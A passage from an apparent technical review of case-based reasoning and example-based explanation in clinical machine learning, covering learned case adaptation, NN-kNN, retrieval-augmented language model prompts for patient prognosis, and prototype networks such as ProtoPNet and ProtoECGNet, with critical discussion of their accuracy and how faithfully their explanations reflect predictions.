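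To fix this, Ye proposes *alternating optimisation*. The program retrieves a neighbour for each case in a small batch and trains the adaptation network on those pairs for a few rounds, keeping the distance fixed. It then trains the distance with the adaptation network fixed. The next batch uses the new distance, so each part keeps adjusting to the other.

When the program trains the distance, it tries to reduce

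α × (error of the retrieved outcome)² + (1 − α) × (error of the adapted outcome)²

where α is a number between 0 and 1 that the developer chooses. Ye also ignores errors in the retrieved outcome below a set size.

Suppose the query patient actually stays 8 days. Starting from A, the program predicts 7.5 days, so the squared errors are 4 before adaptation and 0.25 after it. Another patient, D, stayed 20 days, and the adaptation network subtracts 12, so D's squared errors are 144 and 0. If α is 0, only the error after adaptation counts, and the program ranks D above A. If α is 0.5, A scores 2.1 and D scores 72, so it ranks A above D. Most clinicians would probably find A the more useful comparison.

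Ye compared alternation with two other schemes on five datasets, none of them medical. One scheme trained the distance and the adaptation network independently, and the other trained the adaptation network first and then the distance, with α at 0. Alternation had the lowest average error on three datasets and independent training on two. The comparison may favour alternation somewhat, because Ye tuned its settings after seeing how the other schemes performed. With α at 0, the system retrieved cases with poorly matching outcomes on every dataset and relied on large corrections. *Network Implementation of CBR* (Ye, Leake and colleagues, 2024) takes a first step towards training retrieval and adaptation within a single network, called NN-kNN.

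### Planning radiotherapy for brain tumours

Radiotherapy planners choose how many beams to aim at a tumour and from which angles, so that the beams destroy the tumour but spare nearby organs. This can take a few hours to several days. Petrovic, Khussainova and Jagannathan (2016), in *Knowledge-light adaptation approaches in case-based reasoning for radiotherapy treatment planning*, tested whether a program could suggest the number of beams and their angles by adapting past plans.

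Their case base contained 80 patients treated in Nottingham, each described by six measurements, including the tumour's volume and its distance from organs such as the optic nerves. Copying the number of beams from the most similar patient matched the medical physicists' plan for 49 of the 80 patients, or 61 percent. This is a low baseline, because always choosing four beams would have matched the plan for 56 patients, or 70 percent.

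Petrovic and colleagues then trained a neural network on pairs of patients to predict whether to add a beam, remove one or leave the number unchanged. It was right for 11 of 15 test patients, or 73 percent, which they report as a 12-point improvement over copying. The evidence for this improvement is weak because they tried networks of many sizes and reported the one, with 15 hidden units, that did best on the test patients. With 14 units the network got 8 of the 15 right, and with 16 it got 7.

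Another method did much better without using a network for adaptation. It searches for three past patients at once. One supplies the starting plan. The other two are chosen as a pair because the differences between them should affect the number of beams in the same way as the differences between the first patient and the query patient. The search accounts for the fact that a small change in anatomy may call for another beam in some patients, while others need one only after a large change. If the first patient had three beams and the matching change within the pair was from three to four, the program suggests four.

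This method matched the physicists' choice for 72 of the 80 patients. In 51 of these cases, it kept the retrieved number of beams. All eight mistakes were among the 29 patients for whom it added or removed a beam, so a planner using such a system would have good reason to look more closely at the plans it changed.

To reach that accuracy, the program often started from a less similar patient. In 80 percent of searches, it chose a different patient from the one the original system had retrieved. This is consistent with Jalali and Leake's *An Ensemble Approach to Adaptation-Guided Retrieval*, which argues that less similar cases can give good answers when suitable adaptation rules exist. But a planner who expects to see the most similar patient will need to know that the program chose a patient partly because that patient's plan was easy to adapt.

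The method failed on beam angles. Angles copied from a past patient came within an average of 30 degrees of the physicists' plan 39 percent of the time, but adapted angles did so only 29 percent of the time. The program had to change several angles at once, and it had few patients with three beams to learn from. The tests counted a suggestion as right only if it agreed with the original plan, though Petrovic and colleagues point out that a different arrangement of beams might have delivered a better dose.

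The group had also worked on prostate cancer. *A Knowledge-Light Nonlinear Case-Based Reasoning Approach to Radiotherapy Planning*, by Mishra, Petrovic and Sundar, describes a system that retrieves a similar patient and adapts that patient's dose plan. Radiotherapy planning has since developed in a different direction. *Artificial Intelligence in Image Assisted Radiation Oncology*, a 2026 review, describes models that learn from large collections of approved plans what dose a new patient's anatomy will allow, followed by deep networks that learn to plan directly from raw data. These methods also learn from past patients, but they don't show the planner one earlier patient's plan and how it was adapted.

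### How much the retrieved patient explains

The prediction of 7.5 days uses patient A's outcome, but presenting A as the explanation would be incomplete because an adaptation network is as hard to interpret as any other neural network.

The network may predict the new patient's outcome directly, without comparing the two patients. In *Case Adaptation with Neural Networks*, Ye, Leake and Crandall (2022) warn that this could happen in some networks that receive pairs of cases. An earlier version, in *Learning Adaptations for Case-Based Classification* (Ye, Leake and colleagues, 2021), takes in the retrieved case and the new case and outputs the new case's category, so it could learn to ignore the retrieved case. The 2022 version has to predict a difference in outcome from a difference in findings, which Ye, Leake and Crandall say ensures that it learns to adapt.

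That requirement guarantees that the retrieved outcome is part of the sum, but it doesn't rule out direct prediction. The network receives the retrieved patient's findings as well as the difference, and adding the two gives the query patient's full record. It could therefore learn to predict each patient's stay separately and subtract one from the other. If p stands for such a direct prediction, the answer becomes

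y_r + [p(q) − p(r)] = p(q) + [y_r − p(r)]

If p is 8 days for the query patient and 6.5 for A, the adjustment is still 1.5 days and the answer is still 7.5. But the answer is now the direct prediction of 8 days, reduced by half a day because A went home half a day earlier than predicted. The screen would look the same, though A would have contributed much less than it appears to.

Good adaptation also makes the choice of patient less important. A perfect adaptation network would reach the right answer from patient A, B or C, and Ye notes that a system could even retrieve the same case for every query. Accuracy after adaptation is therefore no evidence that the retrieved patient is a good explanation.

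One response is to show the size of the adjustment. A clinician who sees "6 days, plus 1.5" knows that most of the answer comes from A's stay, while "20 days, minus 12" suggests that the retrieved patient was a poor match. A small adjustment can still mislead, because +1.5 may come from adding 5 days for age and subtracting 3.5 for something else.

The system could also show pairs of past patients who differ in the same way as the query patient and the retrieved one. A and C are a partial match. C was older than A by only half as much as the query patient is, but stayed 2 days longer, so an adjustment of 1.5 days for the full age difference looks low. One pair isn't enough to tell, and showing only pairs that support the adjustment would bias the evidence. Showing the range of differences in length of stay across all closely matching pairs would be fairer.

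For NN-CDH, such pairs would only justify the adjustment, because the network doesn't use them when it makes a prediction. In the three-patient radiotherapy method, the pair determines the change, so showing it would also faithfully explain how the method made the adjustment. But rules from single pairs did far worse than a network at predicting car prices, so a developer may have to give up some accuracy to get an adjustment that clinicians can trace.

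The remaining option is to leave adaptation to the clinician. Murena (2025) studies systems in which one agent retrieves the cases and another adapts them. If the second agent is a doctor, the retriever should prioritise patients a doctor can easily reason from. A past patient who differs from the query patient only in age may be more useful than a slightly closer match who differs a little in ten laboratory results.

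## Making the prediction itself from past patients

In a twin system, the prediction stays the same when the retriever is switched off. An adaptation network can predict the new patient's outcome almost directly, whichever past patient it starts from. A developer can avoid both problems by removing the network's own prediction and computing the prediction from the retrieved patients' outcomes instead.

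### Replacing the output layer with a vote

The simplest version keeps a trained network up to its last hidden layer and discards the output layer. The developer runs every case through the remaining layers and stores its hidden representation with the patient's outcome. For a query patient, the program runs k-NN on these representations and predicts the neighbours' majority outcome. Caruana's group had proposed the same search, but only for explaining predictions the network had already made.

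With the invented patients, the prediction depends on how the program counts votes. Patient A is nearest to the query patient's hidden representation and did not need intensive care, so with k = 1 the prediction is "no". With k = 3, B and C outvote A and the prediction is "yes". If the program divides each of the three votes by the patient's distance, A contributes 1 ÷ 0.1 = 10, B and C together contribute 1 ÷ 0.3 + 1 ÷ 0.4 ≈ 5.8, and the prediction is "no" again. A clinician therefore cannot work out the prediction from the three patients without knowing the voting rule.

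A vote could be less accurate than the output layer it replaces. *Wrapper Boxes* (Su, Li and Lease, 2024) tested this with three networks that process language, on two tasks, recognising toxic statements and judging how two sentences relate logically. The accuracy of k-NN on the last hidden layer ranged from 0.8 percentage points below the original network's to 1.0 point above it.

However, methods with similar accuracy can make different kinds of mistakes. With one of the networks, k-NN raised accuracy on toxic statements from 82.8 to 83.7 percent but lowered the share of toxic statements detected from 73.9 to 68.3 percent. The equivalent in a hospital would be a system that was more accurate overall but missed more of the sick patients.

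Dong, Boström and colleagues (2025), in *Obtaining Example-Based Explanations from Deep Neural Networks*, tested the k-NN vote at each of the 20 convolutional layers of an image network. On pictures of handwritten digits and of clothing, k-NN often did better than the network itself, and the middle layers gave the best results. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, k-NN matched the network at layers 16 and 19, but its accuracy dropped sharply at layer 15. The number of neighbours mattered much less than the layer, and they suggest ten as a reasonable compromise between accuracy and a short explanation. They compared the layers on the test images, so a hospital would need to choose a layer using one group of patients and then measure how well it works on another.

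Which images count as similar also depends on the layer. For a photograph of a blue car, the early layers retrieved images with the same colours, whether or not they showed cars. The middle layers retrieved cars with similar bonnets and headlights. The deepest layers retrieved some vehicles that looked quite different from the query but belonged to the same class. A vote taken at layer 14 never uses the later layers, so it cannot show what the original network does in them. Dong and colleagues therefore overstate their case when they conclude that the neighbours give a transparent view of the network's decision-making.

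Su and colleagues claim only that the neighbours faithfully explain the k-NN prediction, which may differ from the original network's. A hospital benefits from this only if it acts on the k-NN prediction. If it keeps using the network's prediction and shows the neighbours beside it, it has a twin system again.

Because the prediction is a vote, a program can also work out which cases it would have to remove to change the answer. Su and colleagues removed the nearest cases with the predicted label until the vote changed, then looked for a smaller set that also changed it. They could change the prediction for every test item, but half of the toxic-statement predictions required removing at least 211 training examples. Removing one neighbour usually brings in another with the same label. If a clinician objects to one of the patients on the screen, perhaps because the record contains a wrong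 diagnosis, removing that patient therefore probably won't change the prediction.

Removing a patient from the vote also does not change the hidden layers. If the network was trained on that patient's record, the record still affects how those layers represent other patients.

### A network with a unit for every case

NN-kNN, the network that Ye, Leake and colleagues introduced in 2024, can train the hidden representation and the vote together because it builds the vote from ordinary network operations, with a separate unit for each stored case. The first version compared recorded findings directly, so a user could trace a decision to those findings, their weights and the nearest cases. Ye, Leake and colleagues (2025) extended NN-kNN to images and text in *Run Like a Neural Network, Explain Like k-Nearest Neighbor*. The new version makes a prediction in six steps.

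The first step is *case sampling*. Comparing a query with every case in a large collection is slow, so the program selects a smaller set, such as 500 cases, with equal numbers from each class. Next, a *feature extractor*, made up of the early layers of an ordinary network, turns the query and each sampled case into a list of numbers. The third step measures how far apart the query and each sampled case are on each number.

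The fourth step multiplies each of these differences by a weight and adds up the results. Every case has its own weights, which are a mix of a few sets that all cases share. With 128 features and four shared sets, for example, each case needs only 4 learned numbers of its own instead of 128. Because the weights vary by case, a feature can matter a great deal near some cases and hardly at all near others.

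Ye and colleagues tested this with artificial data containing two measurements. If the first measurement was below 100, it determined the class, and otherwise the second did. NN-kNN was right 93 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for a plain network. It learned one set of weights that ignored the first measurement and another that ignored the second. Similarly, a laboratory result may matter only in patients with a particular condition.

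The fifth step converts distance into an *activation* between 0 and 1, which determines how strongly the case will vote:

activation(c) = σ(8 × (r_c − d_c) ÷ R − 4)

Here d_c is the weighted distance between case c and the query, and r_c is the case's activation radius, which the network learns. Every radius starts at the same value, R. The function σ(a) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Before training, a case identical to the query has an activation of 0.98, a case at a distance of half the radius has 0.5, and a case exactly at the radius has 0.02. Training can then widen the radius of a case that is informative about many patients and narrow the radius of an unusual case.

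Unlike ordinary k-NN, NN-kNN has no fixed number of neighbours, so a query far from every case produces only weak activations. The program still predicts whichever class has the largest total, but a clinician could take a low total as a sign that there is no good match. NN-kNN still depends on k, because Ye and colleagues set R to the average distance between a case and its k-th nearest neighbour.

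In the last step, the program multiplies each activation by a learned *case weight* and adds the result to the total for that case's outcome. It then predicts the outcome with the larger total. The table shows this calculation for the invented patients, with R at 0.6, all feature weights at 1, and made-up values for the learned radii.

| Invented patient | Distance | Radius | Activation | Intensive care |
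|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.565 | 0.9 | no |
| B | 0.3 | 0.600 | 0.5 | yes |
| C | 0.4 | 0.535 | 0.1 | yes |

If all three case weights are 1, the total is 0.9 for "no intensive care" and 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6 for "intensive care". The prediction is "no", although two of the three patients needed intensive care. If training had given B a case weight of 2, the total for "intensive care" would be 1.1 and the prediction would be "yes", even with the same patients at the same distances. The clinician therefore needs to see how much each patient contributed. The totals are not probabilities, so 0.9 out of 1.5 does not mean a 60 percent chance of avoiding intensive care.

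### How accurate NN-kNN is

Ye and colleagues compared NN-kNN with plain networks on several datasets. The table gives some of the accuracies, with the better NN-kNN results where they tried several settings. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers.

| Data | NN-kNN | Plain network |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.986 | 0.951 |
| Types of wine | 0.972 | 0.836 |
| Balance scale | 0.952 | 0.994 |
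| CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.688 | 0.689 |
| SVHN photographs | 0.867 | 0.875 |

The breast cancer collection has 569 cases, so the difference is about 8 mistakes instead of 28. Some of that advantage may come from tuning, because Ye and colleagues tried different starting radii and numbers of shared weight sets until they found the best performance. On the wine data, changing only the starting radius, from one based on the nearest neighbour to one based on the fifth-nearest, lowered accuracy from 0.972 to 0.843. They also used accuracy on the test data to decide when to stop training each model. They acknowledge that separate validation data would have been more robust, but some of their collections were too small to divide again.

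On the photographs, making the vote part of the network barely reduced accuracy. However, the plain network had only two convolutional layers, and its 69 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 is far below what larger networks achieve. A hospital therefore cannot use this result to estimate how much accuracy it would lose by replacing a strong imaging model.

NN-kNN also did not work well when added to a network that was already trained. When Ye and colleagues used the plain network's trained feature extractor and kept it fixed, NN-kNN's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 0.585, while ordinary k-NN reached 0.647 on the same features. The gap was wider on the house numbers, at 0.75 compared with 0.869. They attribute this to overfitting, or learning peculiarities of the training data that do not hold for new data, and to NN-kNN comparing each query with only 500 cases while k-NN used all of them. A hospital that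 wants to keep its present network's hidden layers may do better with ordinary k-NN. To get the better NN-kNN results, it would have to train a new feature extractor together with NN-kNN.

### What the vote explains

Ye and colleagues write that the activated cases "directly lead to the prediction", unlike cases that a twin system retrieves afterwards. This correctly describes the arithmetic. A complete list of the sampled cases, with their activations, case weights and outcomes, is a faithful account of the vote, because a reader can use it to recalculate the class totals and get the same prediction.

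A short list can still be misleading. Ye and colleagues print three film reviews that the model rated on a five-point scale, each with its two most activated training reviews. For two of the three, neither training review had the rating that the model predicted. The model correctly rated one of these two, "I loved looking at this movie", as positive, but its top two training reviews were a very positive one and a negative one. The reviews that produced the winning total were further down the list.

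Weak activations can add up in the same way. A case at its starting radius has an activation of 0.018, so with equal case weights, 50 such cases contribute as much as patient A's 0.9. A sample of 500 from ten classes contains that many cases of each class. A display could reduce this problem by adding one line for the combined contribution of the patients it leaves out.

Even the complete list does not explain why the feature extractor placed two patients close together. In the 2024 version, a feature weight could apply to age or respiratory rate, but with a feature extractor it applies to an unnamed number from a hidden layer. Extending NN-kNN to images and text therefore made it harder to interpret.

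Sampling has a different problem, which is that it can leave out the case most similar to the query. The CIFAR-10 training set has 50,000 images, so a sample of 500, if drawn at random, has about a 1 in 100 chance of including the most similar one. In a hospital, the "most similar patient" on the screen would be the most similar of those sampled, and a second run with a new sample could show someone else. With a larger sample of 2,000 cases, accuracy fell from 0.688 to 0.675 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.867 to 0.841 on the house numbers.

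Taking equal numbers from each class also changes how common an outcome appears. In the neonatal case base described earlier, about 9 percent of the babies died, but a balanced sample would contain as many deaths as survivors. Training may adjust the radii and case weights to compensate, but a clinician looking at the sampled babies could easily overestimate the risk. An alternative to sampling is to compare each patient with a small set of learned prototypes.

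Ye and colleagues did not test whether people understand NN-kNN better than an ordinary network, leaving a formal evaluation of its interpretability to later research.

### Language models given similar patients

A large language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. It can use past patients' records without any change to its internal numbers, because a program can retrieve the records and insert them in the *prompt*, the text the model receives before it answers.

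Zhang, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Fairness of Large Language Model–Based ICU Mortality Prediction via Case-Based Prompting*, used this method with data from patients' first day in intensive care to predict deaths. Their program looks for one similar past patient and adds that patient's findings and true outcome to the language model's prompt. If no past patient is similar enough, which happens for about 30 percent of queries, it adds none.

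The performance measure was AUROC, the probability that the model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The full method raised AUROC from 0.806 to 0.873. But besides the past patient, it included instructions to disregard age, sex and ethnicity and to reason step by step, so this comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from the past patient.

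The case base contains about 400 patients whose outcomes the model had earlier predicted wrongly. About two-thirds of them survived although the model had predicted death. A doctor would see the most similar patient whose outcome the model got wrong, which is useful as a warning but is poor evidence of what usually happens to such patients.

Unlike the class total in NN-kNN, a language model's answer need not depend on the retrieved patient. The model may produce the same answer from the query patient's findings and what it learned in training, then write a rationale that mentions the retrieved patient. Researchers can check for this by removing the retrieved patients or replacing them with random ones and seeing whether the answers change.

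*Prompt engineering does not universally improve Large Language Model performance* (Chai and Zomorrodi, 2025) compared similar and random cases as worked examples, giving three at a time to three models from 2024 and testing them on 36 published teaching vignettes. When Llama 3.3 had to choose diagnostic tests, random examples raised its accuracy from 39.1 to 62.7 percent, but similar ones raised it only to 41.8 percent. Gemini 1.5 Pro did better with similar examples on the same task, scoring 71.5 percent compared with 66.8 percent with random ones. For treatment recommendations, GPT-4o did best without examples, scoring 71.0 percent, compared with 66.1 percent with random ones and 50.2 percent with similar ones.

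The choice of cases clearly could affect the answers, but similar cases made GPT-4o's treatment recommendations worse. An explanation based on those cases might reflect a real influence on the model and still give a doctor no reason to trust the recommendation. The experiment was a weak test of similarity, though, because only 30 percent of the vignettes were available as examples. For one task, that left about four vignettes, and the program had to choose three of them, so the similar and random sets must have been nearly the same.

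*Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage* (2026) describes a system that assigns emergency patients to urgency levels using guidelines and similar past cases. The system agreed with experts better when it had only past cases than when it had only guidelines or neither source. But only the version with both sources did significantly better than the version with neither, so the benefit of past cases alone is uncertain.

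In *Case-matched retrieval improves textual alignment of LLM-generated radiology impressions*, Sorin, Collins and colleagues (2026) had language models write the conclusions of chest scan reports. The models received no examples, a fixed random set, or similar reports retrieved from a collection of 11,399. Retrieving similar reports brought the drafts closer to the radiologists' original text. This suggests that the examples influenced the wording, but a model can match a department's phrasing without making more accurate diagnoses.

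*Retrieval-Augmented Multimodal Language Model with Heterogeneous Evidence Integration for Clinical Prognosis* (Shafiq, Dang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed clinical test. Its system, PRISM, answers 1,443 yes-or-no questions about emergency patients, such as whether they will die or need intensive care. It finds the three past visits with the most similar records and, separately, the three with the most similar heart tracings. It averages the hidden representations within each group and passes the two averages to a medical language model. The model receives no individual record and no past patient's outcome.

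| Past patients supplied | AUROC, original data | AUROC, second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Most similar | 0.909 | 0.861 |
| Random | 0.900 | 0.828 |
| None | 0.899 | 0.830 |

On the original data, retrieving similar patients instead of random ones raised AUROC by about 0.01. That is about three times the standard deviation across three training runs of the full system, but Shafiq and colleagues trained each comparison version only once. Similar patients gave better results on 701 questions, worse results on 633 and the same on 109, a split that could plausibly be due to chance (p = 0.067). The benefit of retrieval is also not very secure, because it almost disappeared when the number of neighbours changed slightly. In a related set of runs, AUROC was 0.890 without retrieval and 0.909 with three neighbours, but only 0.891 with one and 0.893 with five.

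The second hospital provides better evidence that the predictions depend on the retrieved patients. There, Shafiq and colleagues trained the system further on local data, then replaced the retrieved patients with random ones without retraining the model. This lowered AUROC by 0.033, and removing the retrieved patients had almost the same effect, so the model was using something specific to similar patients. A further test on patients from a different period found a difference of only 0.0005, so the size of the effect doesn't carry over reliably to other settings. AUROC also summarises a whole group, so these figures don't show whether the retrieved patients affected a particular person's prediction.

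Shafiq and colleagues point out that a hospital can look up which visits went into the averages, and a screen could easily show them to a doctor with their outcomes. The doctor would naturally take those outcomes as the evidence for the prediction, but the language model never received them. And when the researchers predicted directly from the outcomes of the 50 nearest patients, AUROC was only 0.526, barely better than guessing.

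## Comparing patients with learned prototypes

A prototype network always compares patients with the same prototypes, whereas NN-kNN may use a different sample of cases on each run. Because the prototypes are fixed and there are far fewer of them than cases in the case base, doctors can examine them all before the system is used and look for any that represent a disease badly.

The drawback of a prototype is that it may not correspond to a patient record. With a stored case, a clinician can look up the treatment, complications and later outcomes. A prototype starts as a list of numbers, which training adjusts to improve the network's predictions. It can end up between several patients and resemble none of them. A small set of prototypes can also leave out unusual patients. Someone with a rare combination of illnesses may have a close match in the case base but no prototype nearby.

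### From distances to a prediction

*Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2017) describes a network that predicts in three stages. An encoder turns the input into a hidden representation. The prototype layer stores a few points in the same space and computes the squared distance from the encoded input to each one. The last layer multiplies these distances by learned weights, sums the results for each class and converts the sums into probabilities.

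Suppose the invented network has learned two prototypes, one at (0.6, 0.6) for patients who needed intensive care and one at (0.5, 0.1) for patients who did not. No stored patient is at either point. The query patient, at (0.6, 0.2), is at a squared distance of 0.16 from the first prototype and 0.02 from the second. Greater distance from a prototype should make its outcome less likely, so suppose each distance has a weight of −10 for that prototype's outcome and 0 for the other. The totals are −1.6 for intensive care and −0.2 for no intensive care, so the probability of no intensive care is e^(−0.2) ÷ (e^(−0.2) + e^(−1.6)) = 0.80.

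Training tries to reduce a sum of four terms:

L = E + λR + λ₁R₁ + λ₂R₂

E is the prediction error, and the three λ values set how much the other terms count. R₁ and R₂ keep the prototypes close to real examples:

R₁ = (1/m) × Σ (squared distance from each prototype to its nearest training example)

R₂ = (1/n) × Σ (squared distance from each training example to its nearest prototype)

Here m is the number of prototypes and n is the number of training examples. In the invented network, the first prototype is nearest to patient B and the second to patient A, both at a squared distance of 0.01, so R₁ is 0.01. The squared distance to the nearest prototype is also 0.01 for A and B, but it is 0.10 for C, so R₂ is 0.04. C needed intensive care, but its nearest prototype represents patients who did not. Reducing R₂ would move a prototype closer to C's hidden representation, or change the encoder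 so that this representation moved closer to a prototype.

The remaining term, R, trains a *decoder*, which reverses the encoder. For handwritten digits, the encoder compressed 784 pixels into 40 numbers, and the decoder learned to rebuild the picture from them. R is the average squared difference between the original and rebuilt pictures. A prototype is also a list of 40 numbers, so the decoder can turn it into a picture too. But the decoder was trained only on real images, so the result is likely to look realistic only if the prototype is close to the encoding of a real image. When Li and colleagues removed R₁ from a network trained on pictures of cars, the decoded prototypes no longer looked like real images. When they removed only R₂, some prototypes resembled each other and the set did not cover the full range of pictures.

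The prototype layer barely reduced accuracy in these simple tasks. The network classified 99.22 percent of the digits correctly, compared with 99.23 percent for an ordinary network of similar complexity. On the task of telling which way a car was facing, it scored 93.5 percent and the ordinary network scored 94.2 percent, a difference of one image in a test set of 154.

The decoded pictures were less informative than real examples. All the cars were the same average colour, and the clothing prototypes lost details such as stripes and collars. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the network had learned to ignore details irrelevant to the task. That is useful to know about the network, but a doctor comparing two patients may need the missing details.

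A prototype's appearance can also be a poor guide to its effect on the prediction. One of the 15 digit prototypes looked like a 2, but its strongest connection was to the class for 7, followed by 8 and then 2. Showing the picture without the weights would have misled viewers about which class a match supported most.

### Tying each prototype to a real image

*This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) reports that decoders of this kind fail to produce realistic pictures when they learn from natural photographs. Its network, ProtoPNet, has no decoder. It makes each prototype identical to the hidden representation of part of a real training image, so the program can show that image. Because prototypes represent parts, the network can also compare a bird's head and its wing separately, for example.

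ProtoPNet's convolutional layers turn a photograph into a *feature map*, which in the bird experiments was a 7 × 7 grid with a list of numbers at each position. A prototype is one such list. The network computes the squared distance d between the prototype and each of the 49 positions and converts it to a similarity:

similarity = log((d + 1) ÷ (d + ε))

where ε is a very small number that prevents division by zero. It keeps only the highest of the 49 similarities, then multiplies it by a weight and adds it to the total for each species. For one photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, the best match to a head prototype scored 6.499 and the best match to a wing prototype scored 4.392.

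The first of three training stages adjusts the encoder and the prototypes together, with ten prototypes for each species. One part of the loss draws each image towards a prototype of its own species, and another pushes it away from the prototypes of other species. During this stage, the last layer's weights stay fixed at 1 for a prototype's own species and −0.5 for all others.

The second stage, *projection*, replaces each prototype with the closest list of numbers from any training image of the same species. The third stage adjusts the weights in the last layer and pushes those connecting a prototype to other species towards zero. This makes the network rely less on a bird's dissimilarity to one species when classifying it as another.

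Projection can change a prediction. In the invented network, the prototype for intensive care would move from (0.6, 0.6) to patient B, and the other would move from (0.5, 0.1) to patient A. The query patient's squared distances to the prototypes would become 0.09 and 0.01, and the probability of no intensive care would fall from 0.80 to 0.69. Chen and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, projection leaves a correct prediction unchanged if the prototypes move only a little and the predicted class has a large enough lead.

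In the bird experiments, ProtoPNet ranged from 3.5 percentage points less accurate to 2.9 points more accurate than the same network without prototypes, depending on the convolutional layers used.

Projection restores a link to a real patient, but a looser one than retrieval provides, because the program chooses a patient close to the learned prototype before it receives the query. Another patient in the case base may match the query much better. When the prototype covers only part of an image, the two patients may also differ in every other respect. The comparison can support a claim that two shadows look alike, but it provides little evidence about whether the patients would have similar outcomes.

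### Prototypes for 71 heart diagnoses

*ProtoECGNet* (Sethi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity through 12 channels called leads. The study used PTB-XL, a public collection of 21,799 ten-second recordings from 18,869 patients. Each recording has one or more of 71 labels, which cover rhythm disturbances, heart attacks, conduction faults and other findings.

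Doctors look for different things when making these diagnoses. An irregular rhythm shows up over many beats, while a heart attack may change the shape of a single beat in certain leads. A cardiologist and an internist therefore sorted the labels into three groups, and the researchers trained a separate branch of the network for each group.

| Branch | Diagnoses | What each prototype covers | Prototypes per diagnosis |
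|---|---|---|---|
| Rhythm | 16 | the full ten seconds | 5 |
| Waveform shape | 52 | about 0.94 seconds, all leads | 18 |
| Whole tracing | 3 | the full ten seconds, all leads | 7 |

These numbers add up to 1,037 prototypes, which is far fewer than the training recordings but more than a doctor could keep in mind. For a single prediction, the program can show just the prototypes that match most strongly.

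Because a recording can have several labels, Sethi and colleagues added a loss term that lets prototypes stay close if their diagnoses often occur together and separates them if the diagnoses rarely do. This raised the average AUROC across the 71 labels from 0.886 to 0.913. The best network without prototypes scored 0.925.

The gap almost disappears when common diagnoses count for more in the average (0.907 compared with 0.908). This suggests that the prototypes reduce accuracy more on rare diagnoses, though some of these have only one or two positive test recordings, too few for a reliable estimate. Accuracy also varied greatly between labels. AUROC was 0.997 for complete right bundle branch block, a conduction fault with a distinctive waveform, but only 0.656 for nonspecific conduction disturbance.

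In one example, the network diagnosed a heart attack affecting the front of the heart. The program showed seconds 5 to 5.9 of the query recording next to seconds 8.9 to 9.8 of a training recording, with a similarity score of 9.09. Sethi and colleagues suggest that the match came from a raised segment of the waveform in the leads over the front of the chest. This is their interpretation of the two tracings, because the network outputs only the score.

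The cardiologist and an internist then rated all the prototypes from 1 to 5 on how well each represented its diagnosis and how clearly the signal could be read.

| Reviewer | Representative of the diagnosis | Clear signal |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiologist | 4.29 | 4.48 |
| Internist | 3.59 | 4.73 |

The two reviewers differed by 0.7 points on representativeness, which is a lot on a five-point scale. The averages also exclude recordings that the reviewers thought were mislabelled. This makes sense when judging whether a tracing is typical of a disease, but a network that had learned a mislabelled prototype would still compare patients with it.

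The reviewers saw each prototype with its diagnosis but without a query patient. Their scores therefore show that the prototypes were mostly good textbook examples, but not whether the network matched them to the right patients. Sethi and colleagues did not test whether the explanations improve doctors' decisions, which would require trials with doctors.

### What the highlighted region shows

ProtoPNet explains a match by highlighting part of the query image beside part of a training image. To find the region, it computes the similarity to the prototype at each position in the feature map, enlarges the resulting similarity map to the size of the image, and draws a box around the highest values. This assumes that each position in the feature map corresponds to the same position in the image.

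Wolf, Bongratz and colleagues (2023), in *Keep the Faith*, show that the highlighted region can be misleading even when the rest of the explanation is sound. If the last layer only adds up weighted distances to the prototypes, those distances and weights fully account for the class scores. ProtoPNet applies a logarithm when it converts distances to similarities, which complicates this slightly, so Wolf and colleagues remove it. The highlighted region is less reliable because each convolutional layer combines information from neighbouring positions. After several layers, a single position in the feature map may depend on the whole image.

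They prove this with a tiny network and a 3 × 3 image in which only the top-left pixel has a value of 1. The first layer copies every value one step down and to the right, which moves the 1 to the centre. The second layer does the same but keeps only every other position, which leaves a 2 × 2 map with the 1 in its bottom-right corner. Enlarging this map highlights the bottom right of the image, although only the top-left pixel had any effect.

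The proof shows only that the highlighted region can be wrong. In ProtoECGNet, the 0.94-second window likewise comes from a position in the feature map, three steps out of 32. The branch that produces it uses ResNet18, a common network design. With that design's usual filter sizes, three neighbouring steps can draw on about five seconds of the recording, so the waveform responsible for a match could lie outside the highlighted window. Prototypes that cover the full ten seconds avoid this problem because no narrower window is highlighted.

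Wolf and colleagues' remedy, ProtoPFaith, calculates how much each pixel contributes to the distance between the image and a prototype. It uses *Shapley values*, from cooperative game theory. A pixel's Shapley value is the average change in the distance when that pixel is revealed, over all possible orders of revealing the pixels. Hidden pixels are set to a neutral value.

Suppose an image has only two regions, and its distance to a prototype is 6 with both hidden, 4 with only the first visible, 5 with only the second visible and 1 with both visible. Revealing the first region lowers the distance by 2 if the second is still hidden and by 4 if the second is already visible, an average of 3. Revealing the second region lowers it by 1 or 3, an average of 2. The two averages add up to 5, the whole fall from 6 to 1. The values in the enlarged feature map need not add up to this fall, and the map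 can highlight pixels that have no effect on the distance.

An exact calculation for a full image would take far too long because the number of combinations doubles with each pixel. Even with an approximation, ProtoPFaith took about 90 minutes per image on a powerful graphics processor, so a clinic could not produce these pictures while a patient waited.

To compare the two methods, Wolf and colleagues took the training image behind each prototype and blanked out its pixels, starting with those each method ranked most important. If the ranking is right, the image should quickly move away from the prototype. The table gives their score for three of the networks. A more negative score means the image moved further.

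| Images | ProtoPNet's map | ProtoPFaith |
|---|---|---|
| Birds | −0.0004 | −3.72 |
| Dogs | −0.0018 | −1.85 |
| Chest X-rays | −0.0014 | −8.82 |

ProtoPFaith did more than a thousand times better in every experiment. The test somewhat favours it because Shapley values also measure how hiding pixels changes the distance. But hiding the pixels that ProtoPNet ranked highest barely changed the distance, which is strong evidence against using ProtoPNet's maps to locate the reason for a match.

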